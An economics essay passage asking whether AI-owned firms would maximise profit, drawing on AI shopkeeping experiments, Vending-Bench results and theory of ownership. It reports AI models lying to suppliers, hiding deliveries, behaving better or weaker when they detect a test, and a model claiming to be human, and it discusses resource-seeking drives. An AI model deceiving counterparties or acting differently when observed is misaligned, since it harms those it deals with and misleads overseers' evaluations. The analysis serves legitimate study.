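Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a range of models on a much wider set of outcomes. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and fitted a score to every outcome, much as a chess federation rates players from their games. Larger models gave fewer circular answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Their scores for gambles were also closer to the probability-weighted average of the prizes' scores, which is how the formula treats risk. Developers presumably never intended some of the rankings. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others.

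In the same study, GPT-4o's choices about delayed money fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value drops quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. Many people discount in a similar way. An owner that discounts this way has no single discount rate d. It might plan to save next year's profit and then, when the year comes, spend it.

Hadfield and Koh accept that language models can behave like textbook economic agents over risk and time, but they resist the conclusion that economists can just relabel the people in their models as AI. They cite *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which put survey-style questions about cultural values to leading models. The answers varied a great deal with the format of the question, and a model's answers on some issues did little to predict its answers on others. These findings are compatible with textbook behaviour,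 because a model may rank outcomes consistently when every question has the same format and rank them differently in another format. A firm gets its information in emails, invoices and complaints that follow no standard format, so this instability might matter more in business than in a laboratory.

Lack of skill can also look like an unusual goal. Hadfield and Koh report that GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in a 2024 test of strategic economic reasoning by Raman and colleagues, scored only 33 per cent better than guessing. In a 2025 test by the same group, almost all the models did barely better than guessing on problems about maximising profit. Those results are out of date as a measure of ability, but an answer that fails to maximise profit is still hard to interpret. A model that picks 30 units for the invented firm may have a goal besides profit, or it may have got the algebra wrong.

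Newer models may notice that they are in an experiment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post its author calls very tentative, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting designed to tempt models into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. These results come from a single setting, so the exact percentages shouldn't be relied on much. But if a system behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, tests will overstate w, the weight it puts on acting well.

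### Project Vend

A model gives up nothing by answering a hypothetical question, so it helps to look at what AI systems do with real money. Several companies have let them run shops. In each case people told the system to make money for somebody else, so the results mostly show how competent it was and whether it followed instructions, and reveal little about what an AI owner would buy. Departures from profit-seeking are the most interesting results, since they might reflect something the system values apart from its instructions.

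In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The prompt began "You are the owner of a vending machine" and told the model, nicknamed Claudius, to generate profits, though it owned nothing. Willison reproduces part of the prompt in *Project Vend*.

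Claudius lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It offered staff a 25 per cent discount although nearly all its customers were staff. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. For about a day it insisted that it was a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer.

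Some of these mistakes come from poor memory and false beliefs. The discounts look more like a preference, and other shops showed the same pattern. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and concludes that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular human help. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. In the formula, that would be a negative w on satisfied customers, which nobody had put in the shop's instructions.

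The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools and additional machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures, such as making Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and little to a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, which it installed as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent under Cash, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. One message gave the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, about $64 too low.

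Staff could still talk the agents into bad deals. Claudius and Cash were ready to fix a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When the *Wall Street Journal* ran a machine in its newsroom, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its stock. Futurism reports that the agent, which started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. These purchases are not good evidence of what an AI owner would want, because customers could influence them so easily.

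Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts. This suggests that, at least in those models, the generosity was a habit that instructions could override, since a fixed goal would have been harder to change. However, Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts at roughly the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### A simulated year of business

In a simulation, there are no mischievous colleagues, and researchers can run the same test on many models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, moves stock and pays $2 a day for the location. The run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be judged only on its bank balance at the end of the year, so the instructions set u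 to money and w to zero.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three newer models with the leader, GPT-6 Astra, and examines how each made its money. The paper counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows it made the number up.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
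| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers; hid duplicate deliveries; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds |

Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3, which preceded Grok 4.7, finished with $35. Models still have plenty of room to improve. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance, according to the research group Epoch AI. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

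The lies were often calculated. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. However, the model that never lied made the most money, so lying was not necessary to do well.

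These results look like obedience to a narrow instruction. A system that has to maximise its balance, and puts no weight of its own on honesty towards suppliers, will lie whenever it expects a lie to increase that balance. Opus 5.5 did put weight on some kinds of conduct, since it turned down price-fixing about thirty times when it competed with other models. In 2025 Claudius, a Claude model, gave strangers refunds and free snacks, but in September 2026 another Claude model was refusing refunds. Simulated customers and a stricter prompt may explain part of the change, but it is still a reason not to assume that what Claude wants stays the same across versions.

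A low balance is also hard to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation as a test, according to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recalled from the benchmark's paper how the simulation generates sales, and it suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and came twelfth. Its caution in the simulation is weak evidence of how it would run a firm it believed was real.

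### Andon Market and other real businesses

Andon Labs moved from vending machines to a full shop in April 2026, when it opened Andon Market in San Francisco. An AI agent called Luna, which runs on a Claude model, manages the shop. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

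Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found in September that the $100,000 held by Luna, the AI running the shop, had fallen to $60,000, and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Part of the trouble was the stock, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a great many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags. Luna also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had to be reminded of the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The SFGate reporter also wrote that humans still had to approve Luna's decisions, so the shop is an imperfect test of what an AI would do alone.

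Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona, has had similar difficulties. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that in its first week Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and that when staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. By November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the fees for running Mona equalled or exceeded the café's revenue, which left nothing to cover coffee, rent or wages. An AI owner that had to pay its own running costs could not keep running on the income from a business like this.

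In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems choose the business as well as run it. The 15 real businesses on display include a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a site called Santa Picked Up. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, with each losing between $18 and $503. The systems had more freedom than Luna, but only over how to make money, because Andon Labs had still chosen profit as the goal.

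Luna told Sherwood News "I own and operate Andon Market", but the founders signed the lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs. In a post called *On Running a Real Business*, Luna gave learning as a reason to run the shop, saying that real vendors and broken tools teach things that computation alone cannot. Taken literally, this would be a goal beyond profit that concerns how the firm operates. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, and Luna gave up nothing to write this one. The evidence would be better if Luna chose to forgo revenue in order to learn, and did so again when its instructions were reworded.

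To test an AI owner's goals directly, researchers could let a system keep some of the profit without telling it what the money was for. They could then vary the amount, the delay before the system could spend it, and the wording of the prompt, and record what it bought. None of these shops worked that way. For now, an economist modeling an AI owner has to try values of u, d and w that describe a range of owners, from one that is soon satisfied to one that never is, and look for predictions that hold across all of them.

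## Deciding whether the owner's goals change what the firm does

Uncertainty about what an AI owner wants matters less if owners with very different goals would run the firm in the same way. The economist Irving Fisher found conditions under which all owners want the firm to maximise its value, whatever they plan to do with the money. Economists call this the separation result because it separates the decision about how to earn money from the decision about how to spend it. Even under those conditions, a manager may not do what the owners want.

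### The separation result in numbers

Suppose a firm can spend 100 now on a project that returns 120 in a year, and its owner can borrow and lend at 10 per cent. The 120 is worth about 109.1 today (120 / 1.1), because 109.1 lent at 10 per cent grows to 120 in a year. After the cost of 100, the project adds about 9.1 to the owner's present wealth.

Here is what the project does for three owners who each have 100 to begin with:

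| Owner | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient: spends everything now | Spends 100 now | Borrows against the 120 and spends 109.1 now |
| Patient: spends everything next year | Lends 100 and spends 110 next year | Spends 120 next year |
| AI owner: wants 50 of computing power now and as much as possible next year | Spends 50 now and 55 next year | Borrows 50, spends it now, repays 55 and spends 65 next year |

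All three approve the project. They differ only in when they spend the gain and what they buy with it.

They agree because of the loan market. If nobody could borrow, an owner who values every unit of spending equally and has a discount rate of 30 per cent would put the 120 at about 92 and reject the project, while one with a rate of 3 per cent would put it at about 117 and accept. With loans available, the owner's discount rate doesn't affect the firm's decision. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* describes a two-stage process in which the firm first picks the investment with the highest present value and the owner then borrows or lends to get the preferred pattern of spending.

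The general argument is short. Whatever the owner wants, its spending has to satisfy

spending now + (spending next year / 1.1) = value of the firm + other wealth.

If the firm becomes more valuable, the owner can still afford every plan it could afford before, with money left over. This is true whatever the owner's objective, because the objective doesn't affect what the owner can afford. An owner that has no use for more than 500 a year is a partial exception, because it would accept extra profit but not insist on it.

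Jack Hirshleifer's 1970 textbook, which Econlib quotes, gives perfect competition and complete markets as conditions for the result. Under perfect competition, no firm or owner can influence prices. Markets are complete if owners can trade claims to money payable at any date and in any circumstances, at known prices. The result also requires owners to care only about what they can buy, not how the firm earns the money.

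An AI owner could fail the borrowing test for legal reasons. A company can borrow in its own name, but a lender may hesitate to lend to a system it cannot sue. If the owner could lend at 10 per cent but borrow only at 25, the project's 120 would repay a loan of only 96. The impatient owner would then turn the project down, while the patient one would still want it.

### Money as a means to most goals

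Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, reached a similar conclusion without using a theory of markets. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates it with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Money buys chess books and tutors, and more computing power allows better searches, so the robot would try to acquire both.

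The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Even an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check and recheck that it really has 32, provided that it gives up nothing to get those resources and has no better use for them. So an owner that seems to need only 500 a year might find a use for the rest.

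This argument points the same way for a firm as the separation result, but it is much weaker. It can't determine whether the firm should choose 100 now or 120 next year, since both are money. Omohundro expects AI systems to prefer getting resources sooner, which favours the 100 by some unknown amount, whereas the separation result settles the choice using the interest rate. The argument also gives a reason to want money, but not to earn it by selling things. Omohundro's robot would break into computers and rob banks, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Bostrom adds that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources may often find it not worth the effort, and that rivals may already have taken what was available.

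In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney works out how much of the idea can be proved. He considers an agent whose goals are unknown, and represents this ignorance by drawing the goals at random without favouring any outcome. If one option keeps open every prospect that another does and adds some, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option widens the range of prospects in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. An owner that can leave money unspent can do everything with 2,025 that it could do with 2,000, so a larger profit looks like the better option for almost any goal.

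However, Tarsney points out that most real choices close off some possibilities, so one option rarely contains the other. If the invented firm emits a tonne of pollution per unit, making 45 units instead of 40 adds 25 to its profit but also five tonnes to its emissions, so neither contains the other. We can't say which the firm will choose without knowing whether the owner minds pollution.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful for a goal. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values things like fairness and the welfare of others. An AI owner may have several goals too. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it still refused to infect people with tumours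 to speed up the research. A refusal in a hypothetical scenario is weak evidence about what an AI owner would do with a real firm, but Thorstad's objection does show why the usefulness of money isn't enough to establish that an owner will put profit first.

### Owners who also buy from the firm

A firm's owners can agree on what it should do even when it is the only seller of its product. If the invented firm's owners never buy its product, they all want it to sell 45 units at 55. Disagreement starts when an owner also trades at a price that the firm can move. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, mention a General Motors shareholder who is about to buy a car and may favour low prices, and another who works for the company and may favour high wages.

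Suppose the invented firm sells computing power and belongs to an AI owner that buys 10 of its units whatever they cost. Each extra unit the firm sells lowers the price by 1 and so saves the owner 10. The owner wants to maximise

profit − 10 × P = 90Q − Q² − 10 × (100 − Q),

which is highest at 50 units. Profit drops by 25 to 2,000, but the owner's 10 units now cost it 500 instead of 550.

If the AI has only half the shares, it bears only half of any lost profit and wants 55 units. A pension fund that holds the other half and buys nothing wants 45. They could settle on 50 if they could pay each other. Compared with 45 units, the AI would be 37.50 better off and the fund 12.50 worse off, so a payment of 25 from the AI to the fund would leave both better off. Both shareholders would then favour 50 units, even though that does not maximise profit.

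Economists have studied such cases for fifty years under the name "shareholder unanimity". *Shareholder Unanimity* (Zierhut and Hara, 2025), a survey, sorts the results by whether shareholders can compensate each other and by whether they decide before or after the market opens. Shareholders who decide before it opens have to consider how the firm's plan will change prices, while those who decide afterwards can ignore this because prices and shareholdings are already fixed. Zierhut and Hara conclude that strong forms of agreement are possible in a complete and competitive market, and that the possible agreement weakens as the market becomes more imperfect. Agreement among owners may also be bad for everybody else, because owners who are only part of the population can gain by moving prices against outsiders.

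If the firm is a price taker, the AI and the pension fund would want the same thing from it, because its output doesn't affect what the AI pays for computing power. Vravosinos notes in *Corporate control under common ownership* that owners with stakes in rival firms have a separate reason to give up one firm's profit.

### Harm to third parties

Hart and Zingales are mainly interested in owners who care about harm to other people. In one of their examples, a firm can make 150 and cause pollution that does 60 of damage, or make 100 and cause none. Let λ be the weight that an owner gives to the damage, from 0 to 1. The owner votes for the clean option if

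100 > 150 − 60 × λ,

which requires λ to be greater than 5/6. An AI owner with λ = 0 chooses the dirty option, just as the textbook firm would. An AI system that is indifferent to people, and doesn't breathe the smoke itself, could therefore fit the model of profit maximisation better than many human owners do.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales accept this when the harm is separable from the business. If someone else could clean up the pollution for 40, an owner who minded it would do best to take the 150, pay for the clean-up and keep 110. If the clean-up cost 80, it would be cheaper for the firm not to pollute. Hart and Zingales think it is often cheaper for a firm to avoid harm than for someone else to undo it. In their example, shareholders who worry about mass killings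 might achieve more by having Walmart stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than by spending their dividends on gun control.

Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to maximise shareholder welfare, which includes shareholders' ethical concerns, rather than market value. They propose letting shareholders vote so that companies can find out what they want. They point out that nobody would deny that a sole shareholder may tell the directors to pursue something besides money. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, they add that shareholders are in some cases already pressing companies to take steps that may lower their market value.

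Hart and Zingales's proposal that companies maximise shareholder welfare rather than market value looks less attractive when the sole shareholder is an AI system. They start by observing that a company's ultimate shareholders are ordinary people, who buy free-range chicken and worry about global warming. Maximising an AI owner's welfare means pursuing its objective, whatever that is. Whether outsiders would be better off if the firm had to maximise profit instead depends on that objective.

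Scattered shareholders may also fail to get the clean firm that most of them want. Suppose investors expect the firm in the example to be clean, so it is worth 100. A bidder who cares only about money offers 120 and announces that anyone who holds out will get 110 if the bid succeeds. Each small shareholder knows their own decision won't change the outcome, so they sell. The bidder then switches to the dirty technology, which makes the firm worth 150, and gains 30. Nobody can profit by buying a dirty firm and making it clean, because it costs 150 and would then be worth only 100. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They say court decisions and takeover defences have made such bids much harder in the United States.

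The drift depends on the assumption that people mind damage only when they feel responsible for the decision that caused it. Some other models don't use this assumption, and in at least one of them ethical buyers take over dirty firms. But if Hart and Zingales are right about people, an indifferent AI bidder could buy out a large group of well-meaning human shareholders. An AI owner that held all the shares and minded the damage would be harder to buy out, because it alone would decide whether to sell.

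Competition can reduce the profit an owner gives up by avoiding damage. Suppose a price-taking firm can make 10 units at a cost of 10 each with a dirty technology or 20 each with a clean one, and that the dirty technology does 120 of damage. At a market price of 30, the firm earns 200 if it is dirty and 100 if it is clean, so the owner chooses clean only if λ is above 0.83. If competition lowers the price to 15, the clean technology loses money, and the owner must either earn 50 with the dirty one or close the firm. A λ above 0.42 is now enough for the owner to refuse the dirty technology, but refusing means closing, and any firms that stay in the market will be dirty.

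### Risks that owners cannot trade

Maximising profit is a clear instruction only if the firm can put a price on everything it might earn. Suppose it must choose between two plans that cost the same. Plan A pays 200 next year if electricity is cheap and nothing if it is expensive. Plan B pays 180 if electricity is expensive and nothing if it is cheap.

In a complete market, people can buy contracts that pay 1 in one case and nothing otherwise. Suppose the contract for cheap electricity costs 0.40 today and the one for expensive electricity costs 0.50. Then A is worth 80 and B is worth 90, so every owner prefers B. Even an owner that wants money only when electricity is cheap can sell the income from B for 90 and buy contracts that pay 225 in that case, compared with 200 from A.

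Without these contracts, owners have to use their own valuations. A human shareholder might value 1 next year at 0.45 today whether electricity is cheap or expensive, which makes A worth 90 and B worth 81. An AI owner that has to buy electricity to keep running might value it at 0.20 when electricity is cheap and 0.70 when it is expensive, which makes A worth 40 and B worth 126. The human then prefers A and the AI prefers B, and there is no market price to settle the disagreement. Grossman and Hart go further in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies* (1979), arguing that profit maximisation is not well defined here because nobody can add up profits from different dates and circumstances into a single figure.

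They propose instead that the firm maximise the sum of its shareholders' valuations, weighted by their initial stakes. If the AI owned a tenth of the firm and human shareholders the rest, A would score 85 and B would score 85.5. The firm would choose B, even though people who preferred A owned nine-tenths of its shares. The rule has critics, and Zierhut and Hara describe a later example in which all the original shareholders would gain by departing from it and compensating each other.

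Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, showed that if a firm is negligible relative to the economy, its shareholders want it to maximise the market value of its shares, even in an incomplete market. But they may still disagree about how to do that.

An owner with all its wealth in one firm is especially likely to let its own attitude to risk affect the firm. Lyandres, Marchica and colleagues (2015), in *Owners' diversification and firm investment*, note that many human-owned firms have such controlling owners. An AI owner that began with a single company and could not easily buy shares in others would be in the same position. An AI owner's lifespan may also matter. Zierhut and Hara think that profit maximisation is more likely to hold in economies where owners outlive firms, though they say researchers have paid little attention to the question.

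### An owner that values sales

An owner may also care about what the firm makes or how. Zingales (2019), in slides also titled *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, uses the example of Ed Stack of the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods, who said he didn't really care about the financial implication of a decision on gun sales. An AI system that learned during training to please customers might also not care much about the financial implications of its decisions.

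Suppose the invented firm's AI owner values each unit sold at 20, on top of the profit. It maximises

(90Q − Q²) + 20Q = 110Q − Q²,

which is highest at 55 units. Output therefore rises from 45 to 55 and the price falls from 55 to 45. Revenue happens to stay at 2,475, but production now costs 550 instead of 450, so profit falls from 2,025 to 1,925.

The owner gives up 100 of profit, and customers gain 500. They save 450 by paying 10 less for each of the 45 units they would have bought anyway. They gain another 50 from buying 10 more units, each worth on average 5 more to them than the new price. If the firm had kept selling 45 units at 55 and the owner had given customers 100 in cash, they would have gained only 100. The profit and the good deed are inseparable here, much as in the Walmart case, because the firm was making its profit partly by keeping output low.

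An owner that values each unit sold at v will sell 45 + v/2 units and give up (v/2)² of profit. With v = 2, the firm sells 46 units and gives up only 1, so a mild preference barely reduces profit. But the loss grows with the square of v, and at v = 90 the firm sells 90 units at a price of 10, which is what each unit costs to make, so it earns no profit. An owner that valued sales even more would need money from elsewhere to cover the firm's losses.

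### Goals that hurt customers

With a different goal, the same freedom could work against customers. Suppose the firm sells computing power and the AI owner wants other systems to have less of it. If the owner counts each unit sold as a loss of 20, the firm sells 35 units at 65. Compared with a profit maximiser, it charges 10 more per unit and sells 10 fewer units, which leaves customers 400 worse off. Profit is again 1,925. An investor who looked only at the accounts might conclude that this owner and the generous one were equally bad at business, but comparing their prices would show the difference.

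A low price doesn't prove good intentions either. Suppose the firm can add a feature that makes its product hard to stop using. It costs 2 per unit and does each buyer 15 of harm that they don't foresee. The feature brings in no extra sales, so a profit maximiser leaves it out. An AI owner that values the extra use at 6 per unit adds it, lowers the price to 53 and sells 47 units. Buyers think they have a slightly better deal, but after subtracting the harm, their total gain from the product is about 400, down from about 1,010.

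### A checklist for "profit maximiser"

The description is sound for an AI-owned firm if the answer to all of these questions is yes, or nearly so:

1. Does the manager do what the owner wants? If not, predict the firm's behaviour from the manager's goals.
2. Does the owner still have a use for more money? If not, it may tolerate waste or caution that a hungrier owner would stop.
3. Can it borrow and lend at about the same rate? If not, its own discount rate will affect which projects the firm accepts.
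4. Can it trade or insure against the firm's main risks? If not, find out when it most needs money.
5. Does it stay out of the markets where the firm can move prices? If not, subtract what it pays there, or add what it earns there, before working out the output it wants.
6. If it minds the harm that the firm does, can it repair that harm for less than the profit the firm would lose by avoiding it? If not, expect a cleaner and less profitable firm.
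7. Would it be indifferent between two ways of running the firm that brought in the same profit? If not, add a term for the product or method it cares about, and check whether customers gain or lose from it.

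## Checking the prediction against firms that already have unusual owners

Nobody has studied a firm with an AI owner in the full sense, and there may be none to study. But many firms already have owners that cannot keep the profit or that want something besides profit. Charitable foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, many American hospitals are non-profits, and workers own some factories. If the separation result is a good guide, these firms' behavior should depend little on how their owners plan to use the money, but it should reflect what the owners want for the firm itself.

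### Companies that belong to foundations

An industrial foundation is a non-profit organisation that controls a company. The company's founder usually gives the foundation the shares and can never take them back. Nobody has a residual claim on the foundation, and its charter sets out what the dividends are for. Foundations control about 1,000 Danish companies, which account for 12 per cent of national turnover, according to PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations*. These companies include the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg.

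Most charters combine a charitable goal, such as paying for research, with the goal of preserving and developing the company. A foundation that wants to pay for research needs money as much as any shareholder does, so the charitable goal alone should leave the company's profit unchanged. The goal of preserving the company concerns the firm itself, and should lead to less debt and slower growth. However, Jensen and Meckling's argument about managers suggests that foundation board members may tolerate waste, because they have no money of their own at stake, often choose their own successors and need not fear a takeover.

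*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 Danish foundation-owned firms with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studies 296 listed companies from around the world, matching foundation-owned firms with others of similar size in the same industry. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) reviews earlier research country by country.

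| Measure | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' capital as a share of assets, Denmark | 52% | 42% | Thomsen and colleagues |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years, Denmark | 30% | 10% | Thomsen and colleagues |
| Yearly growth, Denmark, 2000–2012 | 4.8% | 6.7% | Thomsen |
| Yearly return on assets, listed firms, 2001–2020 | 12.1% | 10.0% | Schröder and Thomsen |

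The firms are clearly more cautious, as expected of owners whose goal is preservation. The evidence on profit is less consistent than the last row suggests. In Denmark, large foundation-owned firms earned more on their assets than other large firms, but small ones earned less than other small firms. A German comparison in Thomsen's review found a significantly lower return on the owners' capital. Overall, foundation-owned firms are probably about as profitable as others. Several of these foundations, including the owners of Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, helped fund Schröder and Thomsen's research.

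It is harder to show that foundation ownership causes any of this, because founders tend to give away companies that have already succeeded. A typical founder might set up a foundation 30 years after starting the business, so a firm that failed in its tenth year would never have become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at firms that had reached the age of 30. About 30 per cent of the foundation-owned firms had disappeared by age 60, compared with 80 per cent of the rest. Even so, founders may choose this form of ownership for companies that were already cautious. One Danish study in Thomsen's review compared firms that switched to foundation ownership with similar firms that did not, and found no significant difference in performance afterwards.

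Some Norwegian savings banks had no owners. Depositors and other groups elected representatives, who chose the board. Between 1985 and 2002 these banks earned 0.88 per cent a year on their assets, while commercial banks with shareholders earned 0.32 per cent. Thomsen attributes their lead during the banking crisis of 1988–1992 to more conservative finances. A firm can evidently do well even if nobody is entitled to its profit, at least when people with an interest in its survival choose who runs it.

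Foundations' aims seem to affect more than borrowing and growth. In *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies scored higher than matched firms on environmental and social measures, and committed to larger emission cuts after the Paris climate agreement. Hart and Zingales would expect this of owners who care about a harm that is cheaper to avoid than to repair.

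How closely a foundation supervises its company may matter too. Hansmann and Thomsen measured the "managerial distance" between the two, which is greater when, for example, different people sit on the two boards. Their data covered 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to a seminar notice, *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (Tinbergen Institute, 2012). Companies more distant from their foundations performed better. They argue that a distant board sees roughly what an outside investor would see, and so makes similar decisions.

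In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation reduced this distance. It used its 77 per cent of the votes to force through a new company board over the protests of some investors (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), and its chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chairman of the company as well. BioSpace reported that the foundation wanted more aggressive changes and that the new board would support the chief executive's restructuring. That plan cuts about 9,000 of the company's 78,400 jobs, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*. The foundation's charitable purpose did not stop it from backing the sort of cuts that an impatient shareholder might demand. *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026) reports that Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, thinks the affair confirmed that her foundation should go in the other direction.

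### Non-profit hospitals

Many non-profit hospitals say they aim to care for the community, including people who cannot pay. If they do, a non-profit that receives extra money should spend more of it on poor patients than a for-profit hospital would.

The economist Mark Duggan tested this using a federal programme that paid California's hospitals several billion dollars over five years to increase care for the poor. Because the programme changed what hospitals could earn by treating low-income patients, Duggan could compare how non-profit, for-profit and public hospitals responded. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary, *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, virtually none of the money led to more staff, equipment or other medical resources. Non-profit and for-profit hospitals differed much less from each other than from public ones, and the non-profits were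 no more altruistic than the for-profits.

Duggan's follow-up, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, found that non-profits responded more strongly to the payments if they had many for-profit hospitals nearby. Differences in how much money the non-profits had did not explain this. Duggan thinks stronger competition probably does, and differences in the make-up of the hospitals' governing boards fit this explanation.

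Eleven years of detailed data on hospital competition show no sign that non-profit hospitals provide more charity care as they gain market power. They should provide more if competition were all that limited their generosity. The people who run them may instead want a bigger or richer hospital. Predicting an AI owner's behaviour from its mission statement could be a mistake for the same reason.

Public hospitals behave differently because they have a soft budget constraint, meaning that somebody else covers their losses. In California, local governments tended to cut their subsidies when a public hospital's revenue rose, so the hospital had less to gain from seeking the payments. The difference also appears when public hospitals are privatised. Duggan and co-authors found that admissions fell by 8.5 per cent and full-time staff by 8 per cent on average, according to the Stanford Institute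 for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). An owner can depart a long way from maximising profit if it has money from elsewhere, and an AI owner might have such money if it owned several firms.

### Firms that belong to their workers

The members of a worker cooperative share its earnings, so they might care about income per worker rather than total profit. In 1958, the economist Benjamin Ward predicted that a firm with this goal may, surprisingly, produce less when the price of its product rises. Law (1977), in *The Illyrian Firm and Fellner's Union-Management Model*, credits Ward with the founding paper on what economists call the "Illyrian firm".

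Suppose L workers can make 10 × √L units, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. The firm also pays 1,000 for rent and machinery, and it is a price taker that sells at a price P. Then

income per worker = (P × 10√L − 1,000) / L.

At a price of 20, income per worker is highest with 100 workers. They make 100 units, take in 2,000, pay the 1,000 and have 10 each left. A profit-maximising firm that paid a wage of 10 would also employ 100 people and would just break even.

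Now the price rises to 25. If the cooperative keeps everyone, income per worker rises to 15. But the last worker adds only about 12.5 to revenue and takes home 15, so the others would be slightly better off without that person. The same reasoning applies until only 64 workers remain, making 80 units and earning about 15.63 each. The profit-maximising firm keeps hiring as long as an extra worker adds more than the wage of 10, so it expands to about 156 workers and 125 units.

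The difference arises because an extra colleague helps the cooperative's members pay the rent but also takes an equal share of the income. When the price rises, the rent stays the same and the share grows, so the members have less reason to take on colleagues.

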